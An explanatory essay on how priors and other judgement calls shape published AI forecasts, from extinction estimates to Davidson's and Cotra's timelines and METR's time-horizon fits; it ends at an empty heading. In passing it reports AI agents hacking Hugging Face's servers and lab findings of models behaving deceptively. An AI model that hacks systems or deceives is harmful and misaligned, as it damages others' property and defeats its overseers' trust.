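# Disclosing priors in published forecasts of AI capability and AI catastrophe

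## What a prior is and where it enters an AI forecast

Most published forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are either capability forecasts or catastrophic-risk estimates. A capability forecast gives a date, or a spread of dates, by which AI systems will be able to do some stated thing, such as most paid work. A catastrophic-risk estimate, which the press calls p(doom), gives the probability that AI causes harm above some threshold, up to human extinction. Both combine evidence with judgement. The judgement that usually matters most is the prior, which is the probability a forecaster holds before counting a given body of evidence. Readers often see only the final number and not the prior used to reach it.

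An estimate of catastrophic risk set off a public dispute in September and October 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views of his post. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He added his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next ..." He also wrote that the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most capable people, which he expects to arise from AI systems improving their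 own successors. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* stressed that the figure was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, but L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* later credited it to Coxon.

Opinions differed on whether the number meant anything. The data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) called it "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) urged members of Congress to take notice of warnings that it also described as "impossible to validate or appraise". In October the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) republished *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that argues for the claim in its title. By then the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) had joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute and read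 up on the subject, but he wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he still did not know how worried to be.

To judge the number, someone in Gowers's position would need to know the event and the deadline. Hubinger gave both, which is more than forecasters usually give. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set his figure beside a 10–20% chance of extinction from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Nobody can compare Amodei's event with extinction until he defines it. The reader would also need to know the size of the number, but "greater than 10%" is only a lower bound and fits a private estimate of 11% as well as one of 60%. It is hardest to work out what probability Hubinger assigned before he looked at any particular evidence, and how far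 the evidence then moved him.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The chance of some hazards can be estimated largely from past frequencies. The Australia Today's *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* describes how the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate a chance of about 1 in 300 million that an extinction-sized asteroid hits the Earth in the next century. But even for asteroids, past frequencies are not enough. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that no record of impacts gives the chance that humanity would deflect the asteroid.

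Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. It cannot be a frequency, because there are no past cases of AI wiping out a species like ours. Holding a 10% degree of belief in something means being as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blind, from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones. Evidence can bear on a belief without supplying a frequency, and there is an exact rule for how it does so. Shendruk is therefore too quick to infer from the missing frequency that such numbers are baseless.

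The rule is easiest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability after the forecaster has combined the evidence with the prior. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century statistician Thomas Bayes, connects them:

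posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two readers are weighing the claim that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Both have followed the news of the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and both judge such an event four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a ratio invented for this example). They agree completely about the evidence, but one initially gave the claim a 1% probability and the other 20%.

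| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior with a likelihood ratio of 4 | Posterior with a likelihood ratio of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 4 to 99, about 4% | 400 to 99, about 80% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 to 4, 50% | 400 to 4, about 99% |

After the same news, one reader thinks extinction unlikely and the other thinks it about as likely as not. Neither has made a mistake. The second reader's odds were about 25 times the first reader's before the news and still are, because the rule multiplies both by the same number. In the last column, evidence a hundred times stronger brings their percentages close together. Separate findings can add up to evidence that strong because their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if each finding adds information the others don't, so ten articles about one hack count as roughly one finding.

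A posterior is hard to judge on its own because different combinations of prior and evidence can produce it. Someone who ends at exactly 10% may have started near 3% and met evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, or started near 18% and met mildly reassuring evidence with a ratio of one half. A critic would want to dispute different things in each case. Hubinger's post gave neither a prior nor a weight for the evidence, so a reader cannot tell which objections apply.

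In real disagreements, unlike in the example, people also differ over the likelihood ratio. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport traced the same summer's hacking attacks to a narrow class of agents, which have hacking tools and few safety checks and which companies leave running for days without supervision. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own. He treats the attacks as strong evidence that these products are reckless but weak evidence about extinction. A low prior may well contribute to that reading too, but his post does not separate the prior from the likelihood ratio, and neither does Hubinger's.

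Forecasts of when AI will match people across most work show the same pattern as forecasts of extinction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the policy research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) They found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both dates and risk, and that much of the disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definitions. Either different priors or different choices of forecasting model would produce this disagreement.

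### Judgement inputs that nobody calls priors

Strictly, a prior is a probability, or a probability distribution, that a forecaster updates on evidence. Forecasts of any complexity also contain many other inputs that the data do not determine. "Judgement input" is a useful name for every number, weight or choice of model that somebody had to decide, including priors.

An invented forecast illustrates the members of the family. Suppose a team wants to forecast when AI will reach some capability. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon has to double ten times to reach the target. The team's prior for the doubling time has a median of six months and an 80% interval of four to eight months. The median is the value the team thinks is as likely to be too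 low as too high, and the 80% interval is a range that the team thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. If the doubling time is unknown but constant, the target is 60 months away at the median, with an 80% interval of 40 to 80 months.

But the team chose to hold the doubling time constant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from the same six months, the central answer falls from 60 months to 39. If each takes 10% more, it rises to 96. Changing the shape of the curve therefore moves the central answer across a wider range than the entire published interval for the doubling time does. The team could hedge by averaging the results of all three curves, but the weights would then be judgement inputs too. Finally, someone may look at the output, feel that the model leaves out delays in building data centres, and add a year by hand.

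The team's appendix might have a table headed "Priors" with a single row, which correctly gives the median and interval for the doubling time. A reader who doubts the forecast will argue about whether six months is right, and will not find out that the assumption of a constant doubling time had more effect on the answer. Authors can therefore publish every formal prior they used and still leave out the choice that most affects the result. They can do this without intending to hide anything, because the shape of a curve is often set in a line of code that its author never thought of as an opinion.

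Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, list seven kinds of outside information that go into an ordinary analysis, including how to treat outlying data points, which variables to adjust for, and what form of equation to fit. Only the seventh, numerical information about particular quantities in the model, is traditionally called "prior information". They add that the first decisions that use outside information are typically which data to analyse and which family of models to fit. Analysts make both decisions before there is any parameter to hold a prior about. The paper's examples come from drug dosing, election polls and social class, where data are far more plentiful than in AI forecasting, so outside information that isn't called a prior should matter even more in AI forecasts.

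*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* asks analysts for a "paper trail" that leads from outside information through the modelling assumptions to the conclusion, with a reason at each step. It does not accept someone's belief in a number as reason enough to use it. In *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, the statistician Christian Robert (2017) fully agreed that the choice of a prior is only part of the trouble, but he doubted that new vocabulary would make the subjective side of statistics clearer to everyday users. His doubt also applies to the phrase "judgement input", which is no substitute for a list of the judgements used in a forecast.

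The definition of the target also belongs on the list. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two questions are easy to confuse, but their median answers are 69 years apart.

Estimates of catastrophic risk tend to rely less on formal models than capability forecasts do, so their reasoning is harder to trace. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the gap between the evidence and the estimate. A researcher may know from laboratory work that current AI models can behave deceptively under certain conditions. Getting from there to "15% chance of extinction" takes a series of judgements about how well safety methods will carry over to stronger systems and how governments will respond, and no formal model connects the evidence to the number.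 The essay treats this as a reason to distrust the number. It is at least a reason to write the judgements down, since a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

### Forecasts that events can grade

Undisclosed judgement does less damage when forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes, as some capability forecasts can. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. A common way to score such answers is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, the 81% forecasters score 0.04 and the 30% forecasters score 0.49. If it does not,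 they score 0.66 and 0.09. One question proves little, but over dozens of questions a forecaster with badly chosen priors will get worse scores, even if the priors were never published.

Broader capability forecasts are harder to grade. Forecasting platforms have to define "human-level AI" by tests that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues think these narrower definitions are easier to meet and therefore make the platforms' predicted dates earlier. They also note that even experts who know the systems well have no track record on this question.

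Forecasts of human extinction are hard to test by waiting. In the *Financial Times* of 23 September 2026, Tim Harford recalled the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague expert predictions, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait. Harford observed that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the second is 1.11. Someone who started out undecided between them would barely change their mind after ten years. Cosmos Institute contrasts such forecasts with epidemic models during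 COVID-19, which used hospital data to predict deaths that researchers could check against actual ones.

Surveys do not avoid this problem. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey on the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment, in which the median answer was 10% and the middle half ranged from 1% to 25%. That range measures disagreement between respondents, not one forecaster's uncertainty, and adding respondents would not narrow it.

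Forecasting smaller harms partly solves this problem. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. People can observe the smaller losses, so that part of the list will in time produce a record. To estimate the chance of extinction from that record, a forecaster must also judge how steeply the probability falls as the harm grows, and the record can establish that slope only over the range of losses that have already happened.

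## Priors over when advanced AI arrives

Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published long forecasts in 2020 and 2021 in which readers can see the prior. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from how long ambitious research projects tend to take and deliberately ignores everything AI systems could already do. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody could afford it. Both researchers wrote that much of the result was their own judgement, but the decisive judgement is much easier to find in Davidson's report than in Cotra's.

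### Counting years of failure

Davidson forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human can, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which people usually treat as the start of the field. This person has learned only how much effort was going into AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI by some later year.

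The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple answer to questions of this kind. Suppose someone knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

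Davidson kept the real trials but changed the imaginary ones. Let f be the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of effort produces AGI. In the version he mostly used, the forecaster starts as if they had seen 1/f imaginary trials, one of which succeeded. Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2. After n real failures, the forecaster has one success in 1/f + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n).

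To get the chance over several trials, write a for 1/f + n and multiply the chances of failure. The next trial fails with probability (a − 1)/a, the one after it with probability a/(a + 1), the one after that with probability (a + 1)/(a + 2), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of failing m times in a row is (a − 1)/(a + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the rule:

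chance of success in the next m trials = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

If each year from 1957 counts as a trial, all 69 trials to the end of 2025 failed, so n is 69. For the ten years to the end of 2035, m is 10. Laplace's rule then gives 10/(2 + 69 + 9), which is 12.5%. In the last column of the table, the count starts in 2001 instead, which leaves only 25 failures.

| First-trial probability f | Chance of AGI in 2026–2035, counting from 1957 | Same, counting from 2001 |
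|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.5% | 27.8% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |

Laplace's rule gives the highest figures and is the hardest to defend. It implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, which it shouldn't. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short the trial is. Davidson avoided this by choosing f and the trial together. If a forecaster decides, for example, that the first 20 years of effort had a 10% chance of success, shorter trials get a smaller f.

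Under the formula, the decades of failure lower the forecast more when f is high. At f = 1/2, the 69 failures cut the ten-year chance from 91% to 12.5%. At f = 1/300, they cut it only from 3.2% to 2.6%, since someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from seven decades without it. Davidson found that the failures alone could not push the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. Many people think AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have been trying for so long, but to go below that figure, a forecaster must also have believed before the research started that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

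The start date matters mostly when f is large, as the table shows. Davidson considered 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then. A sceptic could move the start back to 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2% for any reasonable f. Davidson thought this gave ancient years far too much weight, because technology barely advanced in most of them. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was then about 3%, compared with 4.2% for a 1956 start.

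Redefining the trial changes the estimate more. One of Davidson's alternatives counts each 1% increase in cumulative AI research as a trial. He took 4.3% a year, the long-run growth in the number of US researchers, as typical for a research field, and estimated that AI research was growing at about 11%. Each year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field, so the 64 years to 2020 count as roughly 159 years and the 16 years to 2036 as roughly 40. With f = 1/300, the formula then gives 8%, about double the result from calendar years. His third definition uses growth in the computation used to develop the largest AI system, which was rising faster still. It gave a central figure of 15%, though part of the increase comes from a later start date.

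### Where the inputs came from

Since f matters most, it needs the best justification. Davidson drew on four reference classes and called the resulting arguments fairly weak. He thought the most relevant class was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from the list, he conservatively estimated f at 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century. An optimistic reading of the same class gave 1/50.

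Davidson used the second class as a check, arguing that f should be below 1/100. Scientific fields are pursuing many transformative technologies at once, and if each had a high f, we should expect many breakthroughs every decade. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested an f below 1/130. Mathematicians resolve famous conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson had the best data for this class but thought it the least like AGI. He chose an f of 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, without using a formula to combine the four classes.

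He then averaged over the different kinds of trial and added some probability that AGI is impossible. The weights below are the starting weights, which the model then adjusts according to how probable each version made the lack of AGI by 2020.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, yearly trials | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 rather than 1956 | 0% | 15% | 80% |
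| Weight on calendar-year trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research-effort trials | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation trials | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson stated plainly that he set the weights "using intuition". Readers can therefore tell that the range from 1% to 18% is a range of opinions he found reasonable, not a margin of error.

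The 8% is also easy to misuse. Davidson meant it only as a prior, and his framework gives the same answer whether the AI systems of 2020 were useless or nearly at human level. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central figure for 2036 would drop to 4.6%. The framework's probability therefore fell over a period in which, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and computation-based models moved into the 2030s. These changes are compatible. Someone who accepts 4.6% as a prior but thinks AGI by 2036 is as likely as not must believe that the progress they have seen is about 21 times more probable if AGI is coming by then than if it isn't, and others can dispute that claim.

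### Objections from the forum

The most useful criticism came within days, when Davidson (2021) posted *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nuño Sempere, who was tempted to stay with Laplace's rule, pointed out that the Dartmouth researchers had been wildly optimistic, proposing to make significant progress on machine intelligence with ten people in one summer. A 50% first-trial probability was therefore perhaps not a silly belief in 1956. Davidson replied that it would have been wrong even if they had believed it, because even his best examples of quick technological progress took over 50 years on average. He conceded that their optimism was some reason for a higher f.

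Sempere also observed that the length of a trial stops mattering once enough time has passed, since counting in days and counting in years both gave him about 10% for the years 2028 to 2036. Davidson agreed about the later years, but thought the absurd predictions for the early ones showed that something was wrong with the rule. He also considered someone who in 1956 gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that by 2020, with no AGI, this person should be over 90% sure that AGI is impossible and give it less than a 2% chance of arriving by 2036. If they used f = 1/100 instead, the chance by 2036 would be higher, at 6.3%, even though they started with a lower chance of early success.

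Sempere's best objection was that Davidson may have counted the same evidence twice. Davidson lowered f because AGI is a "highly ambitious" goal, but people may know this only because researchers have failed to reach it for 65 years, and the formula already counts those years. Davidson answered that the description would have been fair in 1956, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. But he admitted that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range, in which case the range was too low. This is hard to rule out because anyone choosing f in 2021 knows what happened after 1956. The "prior" is therefore a reconstruction of what someone ought to have thought in 1956.

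A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a more basic complaint under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide from the research group Epoch AI. The commenter said a "first trial" is too unclear to have a sensible probability, and called the framework useless. Davidson's report had already partly answered this. He had tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years, their results were within a factor of about two of the simple rule's, provided both gave the same chance of AGI in the first century. So a reader who finds "the chance of AGI in 1957" meaningless can estimate the chance for the first century instead, though the historical record offers only loose guidance on that.

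### Weighing guesses about computation

Cotra's forecast uses much more of what people know about AI. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The basic approach was old. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and that in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra replaced the single comparison with several rival hypotheses, or anchors, about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.

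A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. One anchor is the computation a human brain does while growing up. Davidson puts this at about 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, which is only about three times GPT-3's total. Another anchor is all the computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, for which he reported Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Other anchors fall between these two and are based on training a network about as powerful as a brain. The computation required depends on how long the system must work on a task before it gets feedback on its performance, which could be seconds or years.

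Nobody knew which anchor was right, so Cotra assigned them weights, which are priors in the strict sense. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and put the remaining 10% on the possibility that all of them are far too low.

An invented example with rounder numbers shows how such weights produce a median date. Suppose that the computation available for training, after allowing for better methods, is 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 and grows tenfold every two years. Under three hypotheses, the requirement is 10²⁸, 10³⁴ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which would be met in 2028, 2040 or 2052. With weights of 30%, 40% and 20%, and the remaining 10% on none of them, the cumulative probability reaches 30% in 2028 and 70% in 2040, so the median is 2040. If the weights were 20%, 25% and 45% instead, the median would be 2052. With the original weights but available computation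 growing tenfold every year, it would be 2030.

Cotra's model used a continuous spread of requirements instead of three fixed amounts, so its probability rises smoothly. She gave her median as 2050, and Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts puts it at 2052. As Hadshar explained in an analysis for the Forecasting Research Institute, the model gives the probability that the computation needed for transformative AI is attainable by a given year. The system itself could arrive later, because somebody would still have to build it.

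### The revision of 2022

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. She also expressed these changes as likelihood ratios of about 3 for 2036 and 1.5 for 2050. The arithmetic is right. For 2036, odds of 35 to 65 are about three times odds of 15 to 85.

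But most of the change came from Cotra rethinking her assumptions rather than from new evidence. She had originally assumed that a transformative system must do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could then automate the rest. This lower bar needs a smaller model. She also decided that such a system would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made the anchors with short tasks, which need less compute, more plausible, and she added a separate anchor for direct successors to GPT-3. The new evidence was that AI had improved on several benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted, while companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products. Because the ratio of 3 mostly reflects a new target and revised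 assumptions, other readers should not multiply their own odds by it.

Cotra's new forecast gave probabilities for several dates, which let readers spot problems that its median of 2040 alone would have hidden. It put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by about 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Commenters asked why the yearly chance should dip in the late 2020s and then more than double, and one person replying in the thread conceded that the 2026 figure looked a bit too high. Others questioned the steep fall in the yearly chance after 2040. The defence was that spending on computation can grow very fast only while it is still low, so progress should slow if the boom ends without transformative AI.

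### What the trends did to the forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared the growth rates Cotra had assumed with several years of subsequent data, using John Crox's 2025 review of a later model that Davidson had built on Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation (raw computation multiplied by the efficiency of training methods) to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year. Over five years, the gap compounds to a factor of about 230.

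Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Her largest error was on efficiency, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which roughly tripled each year. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she expected researchers to find it easier to optimise for narrow benchmarks than for a transformative system. Tripling every year means halving about every seven and a half months, so even the unadjusted figure would have been too slow. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which measured progress was much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, which by then included the image task.

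Cotra disclosed this in her report. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers would want to change her assumptions. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the admission at the time, but mentioned it only as an aside. Much of the other criticism focused on the stranger anchors, such as the one that adds up the nervous systems of every animal that ever lived. Yet dropping every anchor except a brain-like system with tasks lasting hours to days hardly changes the model's answer, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. The same happens in the invented example above, where the middle hypothesis alone still gives 2040.

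The model also used a single value for efficiency when it needed a range. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this a couple of years after the report came out for making the forecast overconfident. The model gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the median forecast made in 2026. A range of possible growth rates would have widened the result and would probably have shown Cotra where to spend more of her time.

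Crox's re-run with the newer growth rates gives AGI in about 2030. *Takeoff speeds update*, which also re-runs Davidson's later model, reaches a similar date by assuming faster growth in effective computation and cutting the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that AI can already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. The lower requirement is a new judgement that nobody can yet check. Astral Codex Ten remarks that 2030 fits what people now expect, but this is weak support because those people have seen the same trends. Forecasters have checked Cotra's growth rates against data, but they can't check her anchors until someone builds AGI.

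### What a reader can find, change and dispute

A lay reader can find Davidson's most important judgement in his executive summary, where he says that f affects the answer more than any other input and is the hardest to pin down. His rule fits on one line, and anyone with a calculator can redo the yearly version. Cotra's report is over 200 pages long. Its weights are visible, but the assumption that caused most of the error was a fixed number in the section she said she had worked on least. Readers without a technical background were more likely to learn of the forecast through summaries such as Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, and the inputs given in summaries sometimes differ. Davidson gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴¹ FLOP, while Astral Codex Ten gives 10⁴⁵, ten thousand times more.

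Davidson and Cotra both let readers change the inputs, Davidson through an online tool and Cotra through a spreadsheet. One early reader of Cotra's report recalls adjusting each parameter in the spreadsheet and ending up with a median of around 2030, but this required an opinion on every parameter. Davidson's tool requires fewer opinions, but readers can account for the evidence most people would want to add, such as what AI can do now, only by ruling out arrival in the next few years.

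Davidson and Cotra also differed in how far they stood behind their outputs. Davidson said that his were not his all-things-considered view, while Cotra said in 2022 that hers had been roughly what she believed. Neither statement established Open Philanthropy's own view, which people later argued about. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Cotra's method, wrote that the foundation's position had seemed to centre on her 30-year median and that bad timelines had controlled its funding. A commenter replied that the foundation published such reports to advance the discussion, that its other reports had longer or shorter medians, and that none of them made much difference to its grants for technical research. Holden Karnofsky had defended a looser reading of Cotra's work in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding,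 not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while accepting most of the specific criticisms. People remembered the report's median of 2050, though an error of a decade or two in that figure matters less if the report was only meant to bound the date.

Anyone with a view about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956 can dispute Davidson's f, and hardly any evidence could show that view to be wrong. Cotra's growth rates took more expertise to challenge, but they were claims about measurable things, and within five years people had measured them and found the mistake. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to check influential forecasting models this way routinely, which is possible only if forecasters publish every growth rate along with the priors.

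## Priors in the choice of trend curve and in model code

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has published time horizons for leading models since March 2025. A time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, and Cotra had no such measure in 2020. Several forecasts now extend METR's trend instead of guessing how much computation a brain-like system needs. These forecasts also contain priors, though they look more like measurement than Cotra's did. The priors are mostly in places where few readers would look, such as the equation for a curve or a setting in a program.

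### From task results to a trend

METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest over 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are numbers the program fits to the results. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours if β is 1 but 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

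The next step is to plot the logarithms of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. A straight line means that horizons double at a constant rate. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes, which is about five doublings short of a month of full-time work. Those doublings would take 2.7 years at the slowest of the three rates and 1.2 years at the fastest. A forecaster who picks a start year is therefore also making an assumption about whether the recent speed-up will last.

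The January figures came from an enlarged set of tasks, and that change alone raised the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the other 26.

### A penalty that works as a prior

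Until 3 March 2026, METR's program did not look for the h and β that fitted the results best. It looked for the pair that gave the highest value of

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the observed results, so a higher value means a better fit. The β² term penalises steep curves. Statisticians call this regularisation, and often use it to stop a curve from following the noise in a small data set.

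A penalty of this kind is equivalent to a prior. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the logarithm of the posterior is the log-likelihood plus the logarithm of the prior, give or take a constant. For a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is −β²/(2σ²), again give or take a constant. The most probable slope is then the one that maximises

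log-likelihood − β²/(2σ²)

Dividing METR's expression by C gives log-likelihood − β²/C, which is equivalent to a normal prior on β centred on zero with σ² = C/2. With C = 10, σ is about 2.2. A smaller C would narrow the prior and pull β more strongly towards zero. METR states its log-likelihood only up to a constant factor, so the prior's actual width also depends on how the program scaled the data.

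So METR's program in effect used a prior in which the most likely slope was zero. With a slope of zero, a model would do as well on 20-hour tasks as on one-second tasks, which contradicts the idea of a time horizon. METR now calls the penalty a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Strong models pass most of the tasks, so flattening their curves pushed the 50% point further out, towards lengths where METR has few tasks or none. Weak models tended to get horizons that were too short. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut delays each later milestone in a forecast by only about 1.3 months.

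Having found one mistake, METR checked what other reasonable choices would have done to the results.

| Choice | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| A different curve for the success rate | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for other models |
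| Allowing for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

In one check, METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a pass in the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve gives almost no chance of failure on a trivial task, so a few such failures force the program to fit a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, which shortened the horizon.

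METR also tested which curves best predicted results that it had held back from the fit. The best predictions came from giving every model the same slope, which amounts to a very strong prior that slopes do not differ between models. Predictions kept improving as METR pulled the slopes harder towards their average. The old penalty was wrong because it pulled them towards zero. Without any penalty, the program estimates each model's slope from that model's results alone, and METR's test suggests that this is not the best choice either.

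### Four curves through the same points

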